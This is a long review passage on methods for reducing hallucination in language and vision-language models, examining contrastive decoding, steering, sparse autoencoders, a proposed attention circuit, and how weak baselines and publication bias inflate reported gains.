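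Greedy decoding performs best on all three models and also has the lowest CHAIR-I. On the two newer models, the constraint alone comes within a point of greedy decoding, and adding VCD's or SID's contrast removes most or all of that improvement. On LLaVA, SID does slightly better than the constraint alone, but with 500 images, a 1.6-point gap could easily be chance. The paper's summary extends the conclusion to ICD, which has no row in the caption results.

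Yin and colleagues also found that greedy decoding had the lowest hallucination rate on captions, at 21.6 percent for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, compared with 25.4 for VCD and 24.9 for SID when both were used with greedy decoding. These rates are less than half of those above, perhaps because the captions were shorter. SID with sampling did worse than plain sampling in the earlier study but better in the later one. Neither study reports how many of the real objects each caption mentioned, so greedy decoding's advantage could come partly from mentioning fewer objects.

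As a control, Bendre and colleagues replaced each method's correction with random noise of the same average and spread, and kept the plausibility constraint. On LLaVA-v1.5-7B, CHAIR-S for VCD was 51.4 percent with noise and 57.2 percent with the real correction. For SID, it was 51.5 percent with noise and 51.8 percent with the real correction.

The paper does not make clear whether each candidate token gets its own random number. If all tokens at a step share one, the noise cancels out when the model converts scores into probabilities, and the control is equivalent to using the constraint alone. Separate numbers would be a better control, although the noise that replaced VCD's correction is small enough (a standard deviation of 0.38) to leave most of the model's confident choices unchanged. Under either reading, VCD's correction did not help with these captions.

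The researchers also examined how the correction changed the scores of individual object words. Among the words in the final captions, all three methods raised the scores of hallucinated objects more often than they lowered them. That count is biased, because a word is more likely to appear in the caption if the method raised its score, so they repeated the count for the ten highest-scoring candidates at each step.

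They judge this second count by whether the methods raise the scores of real objects and lower those of hallucinated ones, and only SID on LLaVA clearly does both. But the difference between the two changes matters more than their direction, since raising every candidate's score equally has no effect. SID raised the scores of real objects more than those of hallucinated ones on all three models, by an average of 0.70, 0.34 and 0.66. For VCD and ICD, the difference was close to zero. SID's correction thus seems to carry a little information about the picture, as in the layer test, but it didn't lead to better captions than greedy decoding.

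### Papers that still report gains

The benchmark *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It accepts that the constraint and the drift towards "yes" distort POPE scores, and uses a test designed to avoid both. The model sees a picture and has to choose which of five objects is in it. The benchmark compares scores before the constraint removes any tokens, and measures whether the contrast raises the real object's score more than the average score of the four absent objects.

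For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the contrast favoured the real object in 41.6 percent of questions with VCD, 74.7 percent with SID and 93.6 percent with ICD. The figure was 98.3 percent with a fourth method, AvisC, which contrasts the full image with the few parts that attract unusually high attention. Accuracy rose from 71.1 percent to 77.5 percent with ICD, 81.5 percent with SID and 83.1 percent with AvisC, but fell to 69.2 percent with VCD. On images from two other datasets, the four methods ranked in the same order by average size of the effect.

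These results agree with the re-evaluations about VCD and are the strongest evidence that some other methods do something useful. But the accuracy baseline is again sampling, and a contrast can reduce randomness without adding information. For example, if the corrupted run halves every score, the subtraction multiplies the original scores by 1.5, so sampling picks the highest-scoring option more often. This also counts as favouring the real object whenever that object already scored above the average absent one. Greedy decoding would give the same answers with or without such a contrast, so a greedy baseline would show how many of the extra correct answers are due to better choices.

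Chen, Li and colleagues describe AvisC's result on POPE as genuine suppression of hallucination, because it gave "yes" answers for more of the present objects and fewer of the absent ones. The first three rows come from their paper. The last row is the missing baseline, calculated from the counts that Bendre and colleagues give for the same model and the same COCO portion of the benchmark.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | "Yes" when the object is present | "Yes" when it is absent |
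|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 74.4% | 8.1% |
| VCD | 76.6% | 10.4% |
| AvisC | 76.0% | 7.0% |
| Greedy decoding | 76.7% | 5.7% |

Greedy decoding is better than AvisC on both measures. The results come from two different papers, so small differences in set-up could matter, but they are enough to make it premature to claim that AvisC genuinely suppresses hallucination. AvisC with greedy decoding might still beat greedy decoding alone, and its supporters need that comparison to support the claim.

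Success on the multiple-choice test also didn't carry over to free descriptions. On AMBER, a benchmark that includes image descriptions, 46.4 percent of the descriptions contained a hallucination with sampling, 39.0 percent with SID and 48.0 percent with AvisC. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that AvisC changes the earlier text in ways that encourage later errors. In a separate experiment, they showed that vivid wording early in a description raised the share of continuations with a hallucinated object from 20 to 32 percent. But the model also mentioned more objects after the vivid wording, and the share of the objects it mentioned that were hallucinated stayed at 24 percent.

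*Mask What Matters* (2026) proposes a version of VCD that aligns the corruption with objects in the picture, and still describes the original as reducing the weight of tokens driven by language habits. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) does not use contrastive decoding and reports a more balanced share of "yes" answers.

### Older and newer models

Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2023. Yin and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL. *CONCOR* appeared three years later but still used LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. It found that results can differ between the two models. On the multiple-choice test, ICD helped LLaVA-1.5-7B but lowered InstructBLIP-7B's accuracy from 47.2 to 41.7 percent.

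The captioning result has the best support on newer models, since greedy decoding also beat VCD and SID on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, both from 2025. The layer test, the single constant and the noise control used only LLaVA-1.5. A newer model may have no bias towards "no", in which case VCD's push towards "yes" would only add errors. It may also give its top token such high probability that sampling and greedy decoding nearly always agree, which would shrink the gains over a sampling baseline. None of these studies tested a model larger than 13 billion parameters or one released in 2026, so both possibilities are still open for current models.

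## Steering, circuits and sparse autoencoders as remedies

Steering and related methods act earlier than contrastive decoding, on the activations that produce a model's token scores. Besides reporting a lower error rate, papers on these methods often claim to have found what causes hallucination inside the model and to reduce it there.

Good prediction alone doesn't establish that claim, so the evidence has to build up in steps:

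1. The signal predicts errors on data that the researchers did not use to find it.
2. Changing the signal changes the number of errors.
3. A change of equal size in a random direction, or in another part of the model, does not have the same effect.
4. The model keeps its correct answers and its other abilities.

The third step matters because an arbitrary change can look like a remedy, as the sham methods did on POPE. The fourth rules out methods that reduce errors by keeping the model from answering, which happened in one of the experiments below.

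### Steering on TruthfulQA

Most steering adds a multiple of the difference-in-means vector to an activation. Suppose an activation has two numbers instead of thousands, and averages (4, 1) for true answers and (1, 2) for false ones. The steering vector is the difference, (3, −1). At a strength of 0.5, steering moves an activation of (1, 2) to (2.5, 1.5), halfway to the average for true answers. A random control adds a vector of the same length that points in a different direction, such as (1, 3), at the same strength.

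Steering methods are often tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Inference-time intervention (ITI), a well-known method, trains a linear probe on each attention head and steers only the heads that best separate true answers from false ones. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the steering vectors but selects heads by training a small autoencoder on each head's activations and ranking the heads by how well the resulting codes separate true from false answers. It then steers the higher-ranked heads more strongly.

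The table gives their scores on MC1, the share of multiple-choice questions for which the model assigns the highest probability to the correct answer.

| Model | No steering | ITI | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 25.5 | 27.4 | 34.3 |
| Llama2-7B | 26.9 | 32.9 | 39.3 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 28.5 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 35.4 | 35.0 | 38.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.6 | 36.7 | 42.1 |
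| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 30.7 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.2 | 24.5 | 44.4 |

The abstract reports improvements over ITI of up to 81.5 percent. That figure comes from the last row, where ITI made the model much worse than no steering did. REAL's gain over the unsteered model there is 4.2 points, or about 10 percent. ITI also scored below the unsteered model in three other rows. Zhan and colleagues suspect that ITI fails on some newer models because their attention heads share parts of their computation. But anyone who tuned ITI's strength on a few held-out questions would have noticed the damage and reduced the strength, and setting it to zero restores the unsteered score of 40.2.

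REAL beats the unsteered model in every row, by 3 to 12 points, so the method has some effect. REAL also reaches a higher peak than ITI when the researchers vary the steering strength for Llama2-7B-Chat. The peaks are 42.8 and 35.2, a bigger gap than in the table.

The paper's table also includes several other steering and decoding methods, such as DoLa, but no prompting or ordinary fine-tuning baseline. The closest to fine-tuning is LoFiT, which learns the steering vectors by training on preferred and rejected answers. It scores 59.6 on Llama2-7B-Chat, compared with 37.0 for REAL. Combining LoFiT's training with REAL's choice of heads raises the score to 60.9. Most of the achievable gain on this benchmark therefore seems to come from training on labelled answers rather than from choosing better heads.

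Prompting is an obvious baseline for steering on TruthfulQA, because the questions have so much in common. An instruction to watch for popular misconceptions might help a lot, and Simhi and colleagues found that a plain request to be factual can undo some errors. *REAL* does test prompting, but in a different experiment, where the model must answer either from a document or from memory when the two conflict. In three of the four comparisons, putting worked examples in the prompt achieved 75 to 82 percent of REAL's gain over the unsteered model. In the fourth, the examples made the model worse, while REAL made it much better. Prompting is therefore sometimes a strong rival to steering, and it is likely to be one on TruthfulQA.

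TruthfulQA also makes it hard to tell what a steering vector does. Researchers compute the vector from some of the questions and test it on the rest. True answers often deny what the question assumes, so a vector could raise the score by making the model disagree more often. Zhan and colleagues report that the heads selected on TruthfulQA also help on two other datasets that test knowledge and reasoning, which is some evidence against this explanation. A set of questions whose popular answers are true would test the explanation directly.

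GPT-5-mini separately judged whether answers in the model's own words were truthful and whether they were informative. With REAL, the share of truthful answers from Llama2-7B-Chat rose from 33 to 78 percent, and the share of informative ones from 5 to 28 percent. Both improvements are encouraging, but the combined score multiplies the two percentages, which gives the share of answers that are both truthful and informative only if the two qualities are independent. Counting those answers directly would have been easy and would not have required that assumption.

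### Training the steering into the model

Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) ran the fine-tuning comparison that *REAL* lacks, though on other datasets. Their method, CASAL, teaches a model to decline questions it can't answer. They sample ten answers to each question and call the question known if at least seven are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong. Then they compute a steering vector from the two groups. They train part of one layer to produce the steered activations by itself, so the vector doesn't have to be added whenever the model runs.

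The CASAL paper compares its method with three common kinds of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains on example answers, DPO on pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO on rewards for the model's own answers. The table shows the results on test questions.

| | PopQA: unknown, answered wrongly | PopQA: known, refused | TriviaQA: unknown, answered wrongly | TriviaQA: known, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
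| Original model | 74.4% | 18.2% | 50.7% | 7.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.0% | 20.9% | 35.4% | 15.1% |
| DPO | 24.9% | 19.2% | 33.8% | 16.3% |
| GRPO | 24.2% | 21.1% | 33.1% | 18.1% |
| CASAL | 23.4% | 19.1% | 32.4% | 11.7% |

All four methods make the model much more likely to decline, and they differ by only one to three points in how many wrong answers remain. The paper gives margins of one to two points for these figures. CASAL refuses fewer known questions on TriviaQA but has no clear advantage on PopQA. Its main benefit is efficiency. With 640 training examples, it matched the other methods' results with 12,800, and it needed about a thirtieth as much computation per token as LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning.

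That result is useful, and the strong baselines make it more trustworthy. If the paper had compared CASAL only with the original model, the drop from 74 to 23 percent would have looked like proof that steering could do something fine-tuning could not.

CASAL looks better when trained on TriviaQA and tested on EntityQA. It answers 11.7 percent of unknown questions wrongly and refuses 13.8 percent of known ones, compared with 12.8 and 17.3 percent for GRPO, the closest rival. The paper reports that the error rate fell from 50.7 percent, but that starting figure is doubtful. The original model's error rate and accuracy on EntityQA, 50.74 and 95.82 percent, are identical to its figures for TriviaQA's web questions in another table, and a third table gives its accuracy on EntityQA as 88.59 percent. Someone may have copied the wrong row, but the comparison with fine-tuning doesn't depend on the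 starting figure.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether CASAL preserves the model's other abilities, and found that scores on general knowledge, mathematics and science questions barely changed. Ordinary steering did worse, cutting accuracy on known questions from about 90 to about 10 percent when applied to the model's late layers. CASAL kept most of its accuracy when applied to the middle layers.

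CASAL is meant to make a model decline when it is unsure, but the main comparisons leave out a prompt that tells the model to do this. Kim and colleagues saw many more admissions of uncertainty after adding one such instruction. A prompt might make the model refuse too many questions it can answer correctly, in which case CASAL would have an advantage over prompting.

### Three general tests of interpretability tools

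Other researchers have run the missing comparisons, but for tasks unrelated to hallucination. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues tested how well various methods make a model bring up a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it follows an ordinary instruction. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in two sizes of Gemma 2. The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 examples.

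A language model graded each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so side effects on fluency or instruction-following lower it. A fluent and relevant response that never mentions the bridge scores 0, as does one that repeats "bridge" until the text is incoherent.

Prompting controlled model outputs best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive, even though the test concepts came from labels that other researchers had given to autoencoder features. They were also worse at detecting concepts than the simple difference-in-means method, which was among the best. One new steering method, which learns to detect and steer concepts together, came close to prompting and fine-tuning, so the results don't show that all steering methods perform poorly.

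Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested only detection, on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks such as recognising front-page headlines and telling whether a tweet is happy. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on up to 128 of the autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes. They compared it with five standard classifiers that used the raw activations.

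Their comparison method is worth copying. They imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and only then looks at its test score. They calculated this score with and without autoencoder probes among the options. This avoids picking the best of many autoencoder probes on the test data, which would make autoencoders look good by luck. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without them.

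The researchers had expected autoencoders to help when data are scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, because a few meaningful features should be easier to learn from than thousands of raw activations. They found no improvement on average in any of these cases. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for instance in language, the autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations.

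The feature labels helped diagnose problems with probes. One probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a feature whose label referred to scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the probe's AUROC on the altered test data by 0.024. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could provide many of the same insights.

In their reply to *AxBench*, from May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen changed several things:

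- **Labels.** They matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", instead of relying on descriptions by a language model.
- **Selection.** They dropped features that had little effect on the model's output and kept the 50 best matches.
- **Strength.** They chose a separate steering strength for each feature, from 20 settings.

With these changes, autoencoders came close to the LoRA score in *AxBench* but still scored below prompting. The reply makes a good case that the original test underrated autoencoders, but it doesn't show by how much. The LoRA score comes from *AxBench*'s own concepts, while the autoencoders now steered towards 50 concepts that the researchers had picked partly for being easy to steer. Running LoRA on the same 50 concepts would settle the question. Using a separate strength for each concept may also be a smaller change than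 the reply suggests, since Wu and colleagues' description of how they chose the strength could already mean one per concept.

Developers train models to follow instructions, which is the reason to try a prompt first when the aim is to change a model's behavior. Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that this training can make prompting seem an unfair baseline. That objection would be fair if the aim were to learn what a feature represents.

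These results apply only partly to hallucination. A model can mention baseball whenever it is asked to, so a prompt easily produces that behavior. But no instruction can supply a fact that the model lacks, and a prompt to be truthful may do little when the model is confidently wrong. Steering might help more in those cases. Still, the studies show that a plausible interpretability method can perform worse than a one-sentence prompt, which is a good reason for papers on truthfulness to include such a prompt as a baseline.

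### A circuit for objects that aren't there

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a model that together produce some behaviour. In *Where Hallucinations Live* (September 2026), Hegde, Liu and colleagues claim to have found one that makes certain image-reading models invent objects. These models convert each patch of an image into the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, so a small change in the image can switch a patch to an unrelated entry. They argue that attention in the first layer (layer 0) carries this error into the rest of the model.

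The researchers recognise the circuit by corrupting an image and checking whether the corruption strongly changes early activations and persists into later layers, whether early attention concentrates on the image, and whether noise switches the codebook entries. Ten of 25 models pass, including five existing models and five that the researchers made themselves.

The test's results are sensitive to the cut-off for a strong change. At the chosen value of 0.4, the test sorts the models as the paper describes, but at 0.35 it accepts a model that the paper rejects, and at 0.45 it rejects one that the paper accepts. One existing model that was not used to set the cut-offs passed the test, but it answers "yes" to fewer than one question in a thousand, so removing the circuit could hardly change its behaviour.

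The main experiment ablates layer 0's attention by setting its output to zero. The table shows how this affected accuracy on POPE, the yes-or-no test about objects in pictures.

| Model | Has the circuit, according to the test | Accuracy before | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VILA-U | Yes | 61.9% | +4.2 |
| Lumina-mGPT | Yes | 49.9% | +0.1 |
| Chameleon | Yes | 50.2% | −1.4 |
| Liquid | Yes | 65.0% | −15.0 |
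| Anole | Yes | 65.9% | −16.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | No | 86.0% | −0.7 |
| HaploOmni | No | 83.0% | −16.1 |
| Emu3-Chat | No | 79.1% | −30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | No | 84.7% | −34.3 |

Hegde and colleagues stress that VILA-U improves while Qwen2.5-VL collapses, and say this contrast is hard to explain unless VILA-U has a special mechanism. The pattern is much less clear in the full table. Among existing models with the circuit, only VILA-U clearly improves, and the models without the circuit range from almost no change to collapse. Liquid and Anole stopped producing text altogether. The check on other abilities is meant to catch such failures, and the researchers excluded both models as examples of a working remedy.

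Answering "no" more often doesn't fully explain VILA-U's improvement on POPE. If the questions are split evenly between those whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no", as is usual for POPE, the share of "no" questions it wrongly answered "yes" fell from about 69 to 56 percent, while the share of "yes" questions it answered correctly fell only from 93 to 89 percent. The bigger gain on AMBER, another yes-or-no test, is less convincing. Accuracy rose from 39.7 to 56.6 percent, but the models that almost never say "yes" scored about 66 percent.

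The paper includes a good control for location. In VILA-U, ablating layer 0 raises accuracy by 4.2 points and ablating layer 1 raises it by 11.6, while ablating layer 2 or 4 lowers it and ablating layer 8 or 16 has no effect. General damage would not produce this pattern. Another control, in which the researchers weakened layer 0's attention instead of removing it, fits the theory less well. They describe the result as a graded response to the dose, but keeping 75, 50 or 25 percent of the attention output raised accuracy by 8.7, 8.2 and 12.3 points, while removing all of it raised accuracy by only 4.2. If the layer's signal were simply harmful, removing all of it should have helped most.

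Tuned DoLa scores 79.4 percent on POPE, higher than any of these ablations. The case for the circuit as a remedy therefore depends on the captioning results, which the researchers obtained with VILA-U on 500 images.

| VILA-U captions | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of objects mentioned | Share of real objects mentioned | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.8% | 10.3% | 58.5% | 158 |
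| Layer 0 ablated | 17.6% | 7.1% | 51.6% | 78 |
| VCD | 20.6% | 10.7% | 43.9% | 84 |
| DoLa | 31.8% | 9.9% | 55.4% | 156 |

Ablation halves the length of the captions, which could by itself explain the improvement. Hegde and colleagues sensibly controlled for this by cutting each original caption to the length of its ablated counterpart. This lowered the share of invented mentions in the original captions from 10.3 to 9.5 percent, which is still 2.40 points higher than in the ablated captions, so most of the improvement remains. The published averages imply that ablation removed about 38 percent of the invented mentions and 7 or 8 percent of the real ones.

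But the remaining difference may be due to chance. Before the correction for length, the difference was 3.17 points, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 5.37. The main text gives no interval for the corrected difference, but if the margin of error is similar, the interval would extend down to about zero.

The paper also concludes that ablation is the only method in a sweep of 36 settings that reduces invented objects in captions. But the sweep used yes-or-no questions, and the paper tested only the best VCD setting and the best DoLa setting on captions, leaving the other 34 untested there. The caption experiment also lacks a control for location, which provides the best evidence in the yes-or-no experiment. Ablating layers 1, 2 and 8 while the model writes captions would test whether layer 0 in particular matters for captions. Prompting the model for a short description that includes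 only clearly visible objects would be another easy comparison.

Ablation helped most on the images with the most invented objects, and the researchers take this as a sign that the circuit acts where hallucination occurs. Some of that pattern would appear even if the circuit had no special role, because images that happen to get several errors the first time tend to get fewer when anything about the caption changes.

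To test whether the codebook causes the problem, they retrained only the part of LLaVA-1.6 that connects the image to the language model, once with a codebook and once without. Both versions had the same training data and amount of training. Only the codebook version passed the test for the circuit. Ablating layer 0 cut its "yes" answers from 85.5 to 14.1 percent and the other version's from 13.7 to 8.7 percent.

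A causal claim needs matched training like this, but the brief retraining reduced both models to roughly chance accuracy on POPE. LLaVA-1.6 started at 86 percent, and the two retrained versions scored 53 and 50 percent, where guessing gives 50. Ablation switched the codebook version from answering mostly "yes" to mostly "no" without making it more accurate. The experiment supports a link between codebooks and a bias in yes-or-no answers, but learning much about hallucination would require a retrained model that can still recognize what is in a picture.

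Hegde and colleagues acknowledge that their significant evidence on captions comes from VILA-U alone. Based on their results, ablating layer 0 probably reduces invented objects in that model but also removes some detail. It isn't yet a remedy for models with codebooks in general.

### A web agent that invents buttons

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) are much more cautious about their findings. Their November 2026 case study names no venue, so it isn't clear whether it is a workshop or conference paper. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tasks on live websites, such as finding a used car, along with a list of the actions available on each page. In about a third of 2,071 steps, the model chose an action that was not on the list, often trying to use a search box that the page didn't have.

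A linear probe predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.80 before the model had written anything. The researchers then steered along the probe's direction as the model started to name the page element. At the best setting, this corrected 85 percent of the invented actions but turned 7 percent of the valid ones into invented ones. If those rates held across all steps, invented actions would fall from about 33 percent of steps to about 10 percent.

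The percentages are consistent with a test on 41 invented and 129 valid actions, so the correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 72 to 93 percent. The rate also comes from the best of 30 combinations of position, layer and strength, and the paper does not describe using separate data to choose among them. Doubling the strength from its best value corrected none of the invented actions and broke 97 percent of the valid ones.

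The paper does not report a control that steers in a random direction. The low rate of broken actions suggests that steering does more than disrupt the model, but a random direction might also sometimes steer the model away from a bad choice. This control would take little work, since the code for steering already exists.

The researchers tested whether the steering vector relates to hallucination or to the format of the prompt. They showed the model the same kind of action list as numbered text instead of JSON, and steered with the same vector. The correction rate dropped from 85 to 58 percent. The second figure seems to rest on only 31 cases, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the vector's effect depends partly on the format.

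They also tried the remedy suggested by ReDeEP, the detector based on attention heads and feed-forward networks. Of more than 40 combinations of strengthened heads and adjusted networks, the best corrected 8.9 percent of invented actions and broke 2.4 percent of valid ones. When they amplified single feed-forward networks tenfold, the model produced invalid actions, but some were strings of nonsense, unlike the plausible requests for a search box that it makes without intervention. As in ReDeEP's own experiment, disturbing the model can cause errors without reproducing the way it normally goes wrong.

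A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text didn't help either. The features that differed most between invented and valid actions mostly promoted words with no apparent connection to the problem. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that they can predict the agent's errors and steer it away from many of them, but can't explain how it makes them.

Steering has a simple alternative here. The program that runs the agent already has the list of valid actions, so it can reject any other action and make the model choose again, or restrict the model's output to the list from the start. Restricting the output would remove every error of this kind. But a valid action can still be useless for finding the car. To be the better remedy, steering would have to help the agent finish more tasks than a restricted list does, and the paper doesn't report whether steering increased the number of finished tasks.

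## What publication incentives explain

Many papers on hallucination leave out simple comparisons that would take little work to run. A common explanation is that conferences reward new methods with large gains, so researchers have little reason to look for a simple method that does just as well. No published study appears to have tested this explanation on these papers. The best measurements come from other parts of machine learning, and applying them to hallucination research takes some inference.

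### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews papers that use machine learning to solve equations describing fluid motion. The papers claim that a trained network finds an approximate solution faster than the standard numerical methods engineers already have.

McGreivy and Hakim judged each comparison by two rules:

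1. The two methods must have equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard method also runs faster if it computes a coarser solution, so it is unfair to time a precise solution against a rough one.
2. The standard method must be an efficient one for that equation.

McGreivy and Hakim found 82 papers that compared speeds, and 76 of these claimed to beat a standard method. Of the 76, 60 (79 percent) broke at least one of the two rules for a fair comparison, 14 made a fair comparison and 2 were doubtful. Their table shows that 42 papers broke the first rule and 25 the second, including 7 that broke both. When they were unsure whether a paper had broken a rule, they generally gave it the benefit of the doubt. The papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains.

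They also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and in seven the standard method won. One network went from 24 times faster than the baseline to 10 times slower. In the other three, the network kept a smaller advantage, such as 7 times faster instead of 1,000, so a method tested against a weak baseline may still be an improvement. The ten comparisons came mostly from well-known papers on simple problems, and all ten had already broken a rule, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

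### Unreported negative results

McGreivy and Hakim also looked for signs that researchers in this field withhold negative results. In a random sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both kinds and none mentioned only negative ones. Researchers would produce this pattern if they withheld negative results, but also if they habitually put their best result in the abstract and the rest later in the paper.

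McGreivy and Hakim's more direct evidence comes from physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy an equation directly. Researchers generally know that these networks are slower than standard methods for the problems in the review. Of the 60 papers on them that McGreivy and Hakim checked, only 5 (8 percent) compared the networks' speed with that of a standard method in the abstract. Among the 76 papers that claimed to outperform a standard method, 61 (80 percent) compared speeds in the abstract.

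This comparison exaggerates the difference. The 76 papers entered the review because they compared speeds, while the 60 did not have to. A paper with a fast network that never mentioned speed would not be among the 76. The low figure is still informative, since only 7 of the 60 papers compared speeds anywhere in the text. Some of those researchers may have wanted something other than speed, but most readers would want to know that the new method is slower. McGreivy and Hakim describe all this as evidence of biased reporting, not proof.

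### What carries over to hallucination research

Both rules also apply to hallucination research. The equivalent of comparing methods at equal accuracy is to compare the error rates of mitigation methods when each keeps the same number of correct answers, and to compare detectors when each uses the same amount of computation. The equivalent of an efficient standard method is a well-run simple baseline, such as greedy decoding or a linear probe.

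Three of the 76 fluid papers named a weaker baseline in the abstract than in the results or appendix, and hallucination papers sometimes do something similar. The original paper on visual contrastive decoding and the steering paper *REAL* both lead with a gain over a weak baseline. Both report the less flattering numbers elsewhere, but a reader who sees only the headline result gets the wrong impression.

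McGreivy and Hakim's figure of 79 percent does not carry over to hallucination research. They blame part of the problem on a lack of expertise, because even specialists find it hard to predict which numerical method will be fastest for a given equation. Counting the tokens in an answer takes no such expertise, so hallucination papers have less of an excuse. Hallucination researchers also have to decide what counts as an error and then trust whoever labels the answers. This difficulty has no close counterpart in fluid simulation, where an engineer can calculate how far a solution is from a very precise one. Several of the largest overstatements in hallucination research came from labels and test sets, and a count of weak baselines would miss those.

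### The best of ten equal methods

Even when researchers run every baseline properly, they can report a gain that isn't real if they test several ideas on a benchmark and publish only the most promising. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) describes this practice.

Suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly, and a team tests it on 500 of them. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one, is

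√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. Now suppose the team tries ten variants of a new method, none of which has any effect. Some will score above 50 percent by luck and some below. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, which is 3.4 points. The table gives the average illusory gain, in points, for other numbers of variants and questions.

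| Variants tried | 100 questions | 500 questions | 2,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 11.2 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

Reporting the best of ten variants of a method gives it an advantage over a baseline that the team runs only once. Even if the baseline is exactly as good as the variants, one of them will come first about ten times out of eleven. Picking the best result also inflates the scores of hallucination detectors. With 250 hallucinated and 250 correct answers, the best of ten detectors that give random scores will have an AUROC of about 0.54 rather than 0.5.

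These figures are for independent errors, but real variants usually share many errors because they use the same model and questions. If the variants' scores have a correlation of 0.8, the average illusory gain from ten variants on 500 questions falls from 3.4 points to 1.5. The team can remove the illusory gain entirely by choosing the best variant on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

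If ten teams each test one useless idea and only the luckiest writes a paper, readers see the same 3.4 points as if one team had tried all ten. This is publication bias. It can happen without any dishonesty, and no single team can correct it by being careful.

This kind of selection could explain a lead of a few points on 100 questions about a staff handbook, but not the largest errors in hallucination research. The gains that came from word-overlap labels or sampling baselines would reappear in any new sample, however large, because the comparison was flawed.

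### Small studies with high scores

If good results are more likely to be published, small studies should report better results than large ones, because luck affects them more. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2024) examines this pattern in research on diagnosing brain disorders from scans or speech. Published accuracy in that research falls as the number of cases grows, although a model with more data should do at least as well.

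Their explanation combines two biases. They write the accuracy that a team measures with n cases as

accuracy = A + αn^β + noise

where A is the accuracy that a model would approach with unlimited data. Both α and β are negative, so true accuracy rises towards A as n grows. The noise has a spread proportional to 1/√n, as in the calculation above. Its average is above zero, because teams tend to overfit, that is, to adjust a model until it suits their particular test data. Teams then publish only if the measured accuracy passes some threshold. Saidi and colleagues fit this model to the published results to estimate A, and compare the estimate with a large study that came out later.

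| Diagnosis from brain scans | Estimated A (95% interval) | Accuracy in a large study | Cases in that study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.88 (0.84–0.96) | 0.91 | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.73 (0.70–0.81) | 0.80 | 1,100 |
| Autism | 0.87 (0.80–0.93) | 0.75 | 1,026 |

The large study's result falls inside the interval for two of the three disorders, but for autism even the corrected estimate is too high. The cause of the measured downward trend is an inference. Larger studies may also include more varied patients, who are harder to classify, and that would lower accuracy even without bias in what teams publish.

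The same check would be easy to run on hallucination papers by plotting their reported gains over a common baseline against the number of test questions. If the gains shrink steadily as the tests grow, selection is a likely reason. If they don't, a better explanation is weak comparisons that affect small and large tests alike.

### What reviewers reward and what they notice

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) made an early version of the argument from incentives in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*. They wrote that reviewers value technical novelty, which encourages authors to credit their gains to a complicated new component when something more ordinary was responsible. One of their examples is a re-evaluation of language models, in which Melis and colleagues found that a series of improvements attributed to new designs came from better-tuned settings. When all the designs were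 tuned equally, one that had barely changed since 1997 did best.

Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that reviewers ask whether they would have accepted a paper if its authors had done a worse job. Reviewers should prefer a paper with one simple idea that works and two that failed over a paper that bundles all three without testing them separately. Under current habits, the second paper may look more impressive.

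"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" also lists possible causes, which it labels as speculation, including the field's rapid growth, a shortage of experienced reviewers, and rewards for citations and press attention. Its examples come mostly from its authors' own work and that of established researchers. That was considerate, but it means the paper can't show how common the problems are.

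In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS measured how consistent reviewers are by sending about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment, revisited the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

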